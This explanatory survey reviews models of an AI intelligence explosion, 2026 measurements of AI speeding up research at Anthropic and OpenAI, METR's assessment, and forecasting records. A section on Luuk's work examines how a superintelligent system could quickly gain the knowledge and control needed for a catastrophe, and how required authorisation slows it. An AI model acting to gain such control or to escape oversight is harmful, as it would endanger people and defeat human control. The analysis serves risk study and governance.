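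In this model, growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. Neither side could have got that condition from the verbal argument. Thorstad's evidence that ideas become harder to find shows that β is positive, but to rule out acceleration he would need to show that β is at least as large as λ. Believers also need to compare λ and β, because complete automation of AI research does not guarantee an explosion. If β were 0.7 and λ still 0.6, r would be 0.9, and growth would slow even if AI did all the research.

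The derivation works because A measures efficiency. Doubling A produces twice as many AI researchers of the same ability, so Ord says the result is really an efficiency explosion, or a "labour explosion". He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But like Salvaggio, he doubts whether progress on problems with checkable answers carries over to other problems, so even unlimited efficiency might not bring superintelligence.

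Modelling intelligence directly is harder, partly because there is no agreed scale for it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved by a roughly steady number of points a year on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, and the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. In the growth equation, r is 0 on the Elo scale and 1 on the odds scale. An estimate of r therefore means little without its scale.

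A measure can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. For example, an AI system's average time between mistakes goes to infinity as its success rate on the test's tasks reaches 100 percent. Ord thinks this is roughly true of METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of how long a task AI can complete.

### How long each round takes

In the growth equation, every r above 1 leads to a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that this result depends on raising A to a power. If the rate of improvement is A × log A instead, A outgrows every exponential but never becomes infinite. A might go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million, with the number of zeros doubling each time. This equation could apply if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another.

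His more important result concerns generation time, the time one round of improvement takes. The growth equation assumes that every tiny gain immediately helps produce the next. But a new system can't contribute until a company finishes it, which often takes months.

In the worked example, if each generation takes a year and its gains count only at the end, an r of 1.2 gives levels of 2, 4.3, 10 and 26 after one, two, three and four years. The continuous version reached 3,125 after four years, and half-year generations give 72. With yearly generations, the disagreement about r also matters less, since values of 0.8 and 1 give four-year levels of 11 and 16.

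If generation time never falls below some minimum, A cannot become infinite in a finite time, however much each round adds, because there are only finitely many rounds before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Ord proves that an asymptote requires both that generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period, and that the gains add up to more than any limit. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, there is no asymptote, even if every round multiplies A by an astronomical number. If the times shrink only slightly faster than that, there is an asymptote even if the gains get smaller and smaller, as long as their total still grows without limit.

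Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the machines that print computer chips takes decades, and improving the main training of a model takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes it good at research, so the gains would probably soon run out. He describes a plausible course in which growth starts at the pace set by human researchers, speeds up as automation shortens each generation, settles at a much higher but constant percentage rate, and levels off at some limit.

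This makes a literal singularity less likely, but Ord stresses that even a steady tenfold speed-up could be dangerous.

### Slow tests and required permissions

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, starts where Ord's models end, by assuming that a superintelligent system exists. He asks what else would have to be true for it to cause a catastrophe within minutes or weeks. The system must already have the knowledge it needs or acquire it quickly, and it must quickly turn that knowledge into control of something dangerous. Knowledge and control together must make it competent enough to cause the catastrophe, and it must quickly use that competence to do harm. Luuk argues that most of these conditions depend on fast access to knowledge or control and not on intelligence alone.

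Luuk tested part of the argument in a simulation. An artificial agent searches among 100 possible discoveries, some of which it can test only after it has made others. The harder versions add 900 useless hypotheses. He defines intelligence as the probability that the agent picks the best available hypothesis instead of choosing at random, and sets it at 0.9 for the superintelligent agent and 0.1 for the ordinary one. A test takes one unit of time in the digital setting and 100 in the physical setting, whichever agent runs it. In some runs, ten discoveries that many others depend on also need authorisation, which makes those tests 20 times as long in the digital setting and five times as long in the physical one.

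| Setting | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with authorisation | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with authorisation | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

The times are averages over 100 runs and show how long the agent took to make every available improvement. A more intelligent agent wasted fewer tests but still had to run the necessary ones. In the physical setting, even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time. The superintelligent agent running slow physical tests took about eleven times as long as the ordinary agent running fast digital ones.

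The simulation also illustrates a limit that Luuk derives. When nearly all hypotheses are useless, random choices almost never succeed, and the advantage approaches a factor of nine (0.9 divided by 0.1). When useful hypotheses are common, the ordinary agent finds them too. In the easiest version, where the agents began with 70 percent of the discoveries and there were no useless hypotheses, the advantage was only a factor of 1.8. Luuk concludes that anyone who predicts a fast takeover through new physical technology faces a dilemma, because intelligence helps most when the search is hard, but a hard search in the physical world still requires slow experiments.

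The ninefold limit is less informative than it looks, because it is the ratio of the two probabilities that Luuk chose. If the weaker agent picked well only 0.9 percent of the time, the limit would be a hundredfold. Nobody knows which ratio describes people and a superintelligent machine. The model also keeps each agent's intelligence fixed throughout a run. Luuk argues that discoveries that make others possible represent self-improvement in miniature, but they never make the agent better at choosing. The agent also cannot shorten its tests, although Luuk grants that better instruments could do this in reality.

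He also finds that requiring authorisation slows the superintelligent agent proportionally more than the ordinary one. In the digital setting, the superintelligent agent's completion time rose almost fivefold, compared with 1.6-fold for the ordinary agent. The ordinary agent lost more time in absolute terms, 56 units against 41. Requiring authorisation gives whoever is guarding a dangerous system more time, but in this model the superintelligent agent still finished far ahead.

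The slowness of physical tests is better evidence about what a superintelligent AI could do to the world than about whether AI research would accelerate, since much of that research is done on computers. Luuk accepts that digital settings are the main exception to his argument. He recommends requiring independent approval for dangerous digital actions, through physical keys or sign-off from several people.

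### Attempts to estimate the returns

Other researchers have tried to estimate the values in the growth equation. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues from past data that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI has automated AI research. One objection is that each new model needs months of training. Eth and Davidson reply in an online summary of the paper that better algorithms have historically made training and experiments more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. In Ord's terms, they expect generation time to fall. Ord agrees that it could, but expects it to reach a minimum.

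Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, followed this up with a simulation. It starts when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast, and it holds the company's computing power constant. This gives 900 times as much thinking, but a simple version of their model suggests software would improve only about 15 times as fast, because experiments still need computing power and researchers still get in one another's way. After comparing this with other estimates, they chose a range of 2 to 32 times, with 8 in the middle.

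They also use the letter r, but for the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. This equals λα/β, where α (alpha) is the importance of thinking relative to computing power in research. Like Ord's exponent, this ratio has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate, but the two are equal only when both are 1. Their central estimate of the ratio is 1.2. With their middle values of 0.6 for λ and 0.5 for α, this corresponds to an exponent of only 1.05 in the growth equation, which implies much milder acceleration than the exponent of 1.2 in the worked example. Their full range for the ratio, 0.4 to 3.6, corresponds to exponents from 0.55 to 1.22.

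They reached the central estimate through a series of adjustments:

| Consideration | Estimate of the ratio |
|---|---|
| Past efficiency gains in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Companies also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers could no longer move to ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
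| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Only the first number comes fairly directly from data, and it is for image-recognition programs. The later steps almost triple it, then reduce it to below its starting value. Anyone who rejected one of the downward steps would expect a much stronger explosion, or none if they rejected an upward step instead.

Davidson and Houlden put the chance that progress would accelerate after the initial jump at about 60 percent. This figure follows almost entirely from the range they chose. They spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.4 and 3.6, and about 58 percent of that range lies above 1, the threshold for acceleration. If the central estimate were 0.8 instead of 1.2, with the same threefold margin on either side, the chance would be about 40 percent.

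Davidson and Houlden's best-known result is a chance of about 60 percent that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one. They give 20 percent for more than ten years. The first outcome requires hardly any explosion. They assume that software accounts for half of ordinary AI progress, so an eightfold jump in software progress fits four years into one, even if the pace never rises again. The acceleration is also brief in their central case, because the ratio falls as software approaches its limits. If those limits are ten orders of magnitude away, the ratio drops below 1 after efficiency has risen roughly fiftyfold. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and list "garbage in, garbage out" among its limitations.

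While they modelled a future in which AI does all the research, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, looked at present conditions. They ask whether AI could now keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth to infinity in a finite time. Their test multiplies three numbers and checks whether the product exceeds 1:

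1. The return to research, which is the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives 1.
2. The percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes slightly more capable. They have almost no direct evidence for this number.
3. The increase in capability that comes from more efficient software. They put it at about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, so that tripling efficiency raises the score by about seven points.

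For the product to exceed 1, the second number has to be above 0.15, meaning that each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above its predecessor and 16 points above a model from February 2025. Engineers at the company estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, which over 16 points is about 9 percent a point. The product is then about 0.6, so the feedback falls short of 1. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but that the feedback is getting stronger.

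This does not contradict Davidson and Houlden's 1.2, since AI's contribution should count for more once it no longer depends on human colleagues. But the conclusion depends heavily on the estimates used. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that the efficiency of AI software as a whole grows tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, the return to research becomes about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent per point. The estimated 9 percent would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. If AI has only doubled the engineers' productivity, the 9 percent drops to about 4 percent, and the feedback falls short under either estimate of efficiency growth. In a METR note with the same title as the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calibration "very loose" and say that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

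The paper's qualitative results are more reliable than its numbers. One is that acceleration can be temporary, because the parts of training that AI cannot improve eventually hold back the rest, as in Thorstad's argument about obstacles. Progress may also accelerate only in narrow abilities, such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. These abilities could be enough to keep software improving while AI improved much more slowly at other valuable work.

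Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that new algorithms have helped most in very large training runs. In an extreme version, better algorithms stop helping unless a company also acquires more chips. Extrapolating past trends would then overestimate what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed supply of chips, the situation Davidson and Houlden simulate.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D* makes a related criticism of models that assume complete automation. It discusses a model by Cunningham in which AI systems can do research on their own but still face diminishing returns. A company would do best to let AI collect the easy gains before paying people to find the rest. Human researchers would lose this role only if AI could do every part of the work.

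### Missing data and precise dates

Modellers need outside data to set their parameters, and AI companies hold much of it. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much computing power companies spend on running AI for their own research, although the strength of the feedback depends on it. They ask companies to publish this, along with the growth of software efficiency and the share of technical advances that AI produces. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also argue that the existing data are weak, and add that the models may have the wrong form. A company could test how far computing power limits research by giving randomly chosen teams more researchers or more chips. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the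 computing power, or both.

Better data would not settle which equation to use. If AI capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after, someone using the growth equation would infer that r is above 1 and calculate when A becomes infinite. Ord shows that if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, A would never become infinite. The existence of an asymptote depends on how improvement behaves at levels nobody has reached, so measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule one out without a strong assumption about the equation.

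A precise date from a model deserves little trust for the same reason. In February 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa described an eight-parameter model that predicts 99 percent automation of AI research in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. A simple model makes it easy to see which assumptions produce such a date, but it does not make those assumptions more accurate. In the worked example, A reaches 1,000 after 3.7 years if r is 1.2, after 6.9 years if r is 1, and after almost 15 years if r is 0.8. All three values of r lie within the range that Davidson and Houlden consider plausible.

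## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

During 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators published some of the data that modellers had been asking for. A software company might measure its engineers' output anyway, but the idea of an intelligence explosion gives people a reason to ask whether AI is making AI improve faster. The idea has also attracted funding to investigate that question. In August, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months for work that includes tracking recursive self-improvement.

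Some of these measurements are much more direct evidence than others. A company can write far more code without doing much more research, and can do more research without its models improving faster.

### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, released in mid-2026, reports that Claude accounted for 80 percent of the company's new code and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warns that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

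METR's Kwa (2026) tried to work out what the eightfold figure implies about research. He assumed that the new code was as good as the old and no wordier. Under those assumptions, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

In March, Anthropic also asked 130 research employees how much more they produced with its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which Cunningham and colleagues later used in their calculation. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research explained that a literal fourfold gain would mean Anthropic would be just as well off with no AI and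 staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered such a gain very unlikely.

People may give such high answers partly because they confuse speed with value. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents reported that AI tools had tripled their speed but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. In an example from Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April that cut one kind of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic says nobody would otherwise have done this work, so the company did not save four years of research.

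Another of Anthropic's measurements does not rely on opinion. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. How much this improvement speeds up research overall depends on how much of research consists of this kind of optimisation. If it took up a tenth of a researcher's week, doing it instantly would raise output by only about 11 percent.

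### METR's assessment from inside the company

None of these figures measures how fast the models themselves improve. To estimate that, METR studied Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They looked at test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, and held about fifteen interviews with employees. They did not try out any unreleased models, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out. Salvaggio says Anthropic commissioned the study, but METR took no payment for it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

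METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. It estimated that Anthropic's scores on AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The news site Bot Mutiny set out the main figures in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

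The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. When METR varied its methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR said this number may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to tests than other companies' models. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", and it said 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

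A single jump would be much weaker evidence of feedback than a lasting change of pace. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos Preview arrived, followed by a return to the old pace. The unreleased models that METR added do not fit that pattern. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous reader dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. On that reading, the pace did increase, but by less than METR's main estimate.

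METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at the company described "signs of life".

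Two critics propose other causes. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) points out that OpenAI's models had roughly doubled their pace of improvement once before, in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Nobody credited that increase to AI assistance, because AI agents were not good enough at the time. Anthropic had no such speed-up in 2024, so its later one may come from the same advance, made a year later, and the public data cannot rule this out.

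The other criticism comes from *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026). METR's statement about training does not cover the computing power researchers use to test their ideas. Once Tadepalli accounts for growth in that computing power, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. The extra chips could still count as an indirect effect of AI, since a company has good reason to buy more of them when AI makes its researchers more productive. But a government can restrict chips more easily than good ideas, and Tadepalli takes his result as an argument for limiting computing power for research.

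METR may have had answers to both critics that it could not share. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR might lose access in future because it was willing to criticise redactions.

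Outsiders can therefore examine the rising scores, but they have to take the 80 percent largely on trust. The 80 percent matters more for judging the chance of an explosion, because a speed-up that AI did not cause gives no reason to expect another. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full access would not have given a clear answer.

### A commitment that someone could test

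Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments, includes a capability threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions for meeting this threshold in the version in force since July 2026. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that the cause is the automation of research rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

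Good's argument included no number that anyone could check. The threshold specifies a quantity, a baseline and a cause, so someone with the right data could show that the company had crossed it. But METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values well below and well above 2, and its baseline differs from the policy's. METR's comparison period ran until October 2025, eight months after Anthropic launched its coding agent, so AI may already have been speeding up research during that period. But the average pace over that period may also be lower than the policy's "fastest sustained rate".

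In February 2026 Anthropic reported that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because other evidence had appeared in the meantime, including the results of its own tests. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The staff survey was too small and offered too few possible answers, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating it completely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case relied substantially on non-public material.

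By August, Anthropic had publicly reported that the speed-up from AI was significant but still less than twofold. The private version of the report, which Brinsa describes, gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

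In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, concluded from the published version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 doesn't matter for safety, but it can determine whether a company owes the public stronger precautions. A company that both holds the data and makes the decision can interpret a borderline result in its own favour without saying anything false.

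### What pretraining loss adds

Test scores are less informative when models approach full marks, as they increasingly do on the tests Anthropic uses. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. Another way to track progress is pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage at which a language model learns to predict text, and a lower loss means it better predicts text it has not seen.

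In November OpenAI published the loss on a fixed sample of its own code for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast.

This shows a change, but not that AI caused it. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that the steep drop might come from a backlog of human research taking effect at once. OpenAI had reportedly failed for two years to train its base models at a larger scale, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw does not insist that this explanation is true, only that anyone who credits AI should first rule it out.

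Loss also doesn't measure what a company adds after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Loss can also depart from its earlier trend when broader capability indices do not, as the Swedish site Techkoll reports of OpenAI's models in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. A sevenfold change in one measure therefore can't be treated as a sevenfold change in AI progress.

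The publication was an achievement, because companies rarely share such data. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that competitors would learn where his company stood, but that the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and not pass each one until they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. Two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer published his own company's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that he wanted such measures because recursive self-improvement without human oversight must be avoided.

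### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have increased the researchers' effective labour by much more, perhaps tenfold.

1. AI capability grows through more computing power for training and through better software. If AI speeds up only the software, software progress has to more than double for the total to double. If software normally supplies half the progress, it has to triple, and if it supplies two-thirds, it has to go 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
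2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, doubling labour alone speeds up software progress by the square root of 2, or about 1.4. To speed it up 2 to 3 times, labour has to increase by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the same amount of labour achieves less as time goes on. After several months at the new pace, the gain needed to keep it up is larger than at the start. Cotra suggests about tenfold, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

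A tenfold gain in this sense is as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes outside the company. This is more than the gain from having ten times as many employees, who would get in one another's way. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold. That agreement is weak support, since METR has doubts about surveys of this kind.

The squaring in the second step makes the uncertainty in METR's estimate much larger. The table below applies the first two steps to four of METR's figures, assuming that software normally supplies half of progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

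| Overall acceleration | Software acceleration needed | Labour gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative) | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 (all developers included) | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 2.9 (highest alternative) | 4.8 | 23 |

More computing power for experiments would reduce these figures. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by research computing power to the power 0.45. Making software progress 2.5 times as fast through labour alone takes about 5.3 times as much labour. If the company has also doubled its research computing power beyond the earlier trend, three times as much labour is enough. The tenfold figure is a possible reading of METR's report rather than a measurement.

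Cotra then argues that the gains could compound very quickly, and her simple extrapolation gives much earlier dates for superintelligence. But her third step is also a reason for caution, because if the labour gain has to keep growing just to keep the pace doubled, a doubled pace is not evidence that the pace will soon triple.

The science fiction writer and technology forecaster Naam (2026) bases his argument in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* on this difficulty. He accepts that AI is helping to improve AI and expects extremely rapid progress. But each step has taken exponentially more resources than the last, so better AI may be needed just to maintain the current pace. He calculates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On a scale where 1 is self-sustaining, that puts today's feedback at 0.1 to 0.2, well below the 0.6 implied by Cunningham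 and colleagues' figures.

Naam published this in September 2026 and also wrote that he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's report came six weeks later and is good evidence that progress at one leading company had sped up. It doesn't refute his main claim, because a speed-up that depends on growing supplies of chips and staff can be large without being self-sustaining. Naam says he could be wrong and, like Cunningham and colleagues, calls for better data.

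### Research that nobody can grade automatically

The loop could also fail because the tests measure the wrong abilities. Salvaggio doubts that gains on checkable tasks carry over to other abilities. He points out that METR's estimate rests on test scores, and that tests can include only problems suited to testing. Companies also train models directly on this kind of problem, rewarding answers that a program can confirm are right. He adds that many copies of one model tend to settle on the same ideas, while repeated self-improvement needs variety.

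The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replies that AI research itself has largely checkable results. A program can calculate the loss on unseen text, or time how quickly an AI system masters an unfamiliar video game. Discoveries are also useful beyond the problem that prompted them. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind current language models, to improve translation, but it works for text and images generally. One of his critics, Cindy Wu, objects that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a score that a system cannot cheat. The loss data give her some support, since loss is the cleanest score in the field and still did not reflect most of the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

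Two experiments from 2026 show how much AI agents' research performance depends on having a score. In the first, which Anthropic describes, agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share they closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents proposed and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

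*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes the second experiment, which provided no score. Researchers gave leading agents the central questions of two papers that humans had submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power, and the people who wrote the papers then graded their work. The agents completed all of the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the graders clearly rejected both results. According to Salvaggio, the agents did not change course when an approach had obviously failed.

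Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders may have been harsh because they had answered the same questions themselves. Still, the experiment tested judgement about what to investigate, which most of the other measurements leave out. Anthropic's closest equivalent used 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. Its best model suggested a better next step than the researcher 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had chosen badly, and another copy of Claude did the judging, so both percentages probably overstate the models' ability, and the increase is more informative than either figure.

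Anthropic argues that judgement may matter less than people suppose, because brilliant new ideas arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If Claude takes over that work, each researcher can direct much more of it, even if Claude never learns to choose good problems. The argument is convincing for a lasting speed-up but weaker for an explosion, because people would still choose the problems, and their number and speed would eventually limit the pace.

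### A sceptical paper, one year later

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) compared the theory of an intelligence explosion with the evidence up to November 2025, just before most of these measurements appeared. He found "exactly zero instances" of the phenomenon Good had described. Several of his claims are precise enough to check against others' measurements from the following year.

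The claim that has held up worst is that AI progress had no inflection point at which it began to accelerate. METR's main estimate puts such a point at Anthropic in October 2025, a month before he finished the paper, though almost none of the data was public then. A similar change in OpenAI's loss followed in February 2026. His graph could hardly have shown such a change, because he plotted the loss that an established formula predicts from the growth in computing power, not the losses of actual models. The line would have stayed just as smooth even if better software had accelerated progress.

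Later measurements also cast doubt on El Louadi's claim that gains depended "entirely" on resources that people supply. METR thinks AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, and even by Tadepalli's lower estimate, AI caused some of it. El Louadi had supported the claim by showing that annual research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, shrank from 16.1 points to 3.6. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so gains must shrink as models approach that limit. His broader point that each advance takes more effort than the last still stands, and Cotra's third step relies on it.

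El Louadi also wrote that human researchers had conceived every major new AI architecture. Nothing Anthropic or METR has published contradicts this. The agents in Anthropic's supervision experiment designed their own experiments, which goes beyond what he described, but they did not invent a new kind of AI system. His central claim, that no AI system has shown sustained, open-ended improvement of itself without human direction, was still correct in late 2026. Anthropic, the company with the most evidence of acceleration, says the same of its own models.

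## Forecasts and expert surveys

El Louadi was one sceptic whose claims others could check a year later. Forecasting tournaments and surveys record the expectations of many people, and the answers to some of their questions are now known. Their results allow a rough comparison of how accurately AI is predicted by people who reason about an intelligence explosion and by people who don't. The comparison is rough because organisers usually group participants by profession or past accuracy and seldom ask what they think of Good's argument.

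### Early predictions

Early predictions by believers in an intelligence explosion failed. Good gave two dates for an ultraintelligent machine, 1978 and the end of the century, and both passed without one. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. According to the quotation, the machine would then educate itself and reach genius level within months. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. Vinge's forecast could still prove correct. He wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

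People who did not use the explosion argument could be just as wrong. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

For *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the predictions that had already failed looked much like those still open. A date twenty years away is soon enough to interest people, but few forecasters will have to answer for it. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's, but this result came from a spreadsheet error. They thought a column showed who was an expert, when it recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting,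 pointed out the mistake, and they agreed.

This record is a reason to distrust any predicted date for human-level AI, but it is weak evidence about the explosion argument, which concerns what happens after human-level AI is reached.

### Tournament forecasts and what happened

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were either specialists in fields such as AI and climate or "superforecasters", generalists with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting competitions. The median specialist gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 percent. The participants debated for months, but the gap between the two groups hardly narrowed.

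By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
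| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

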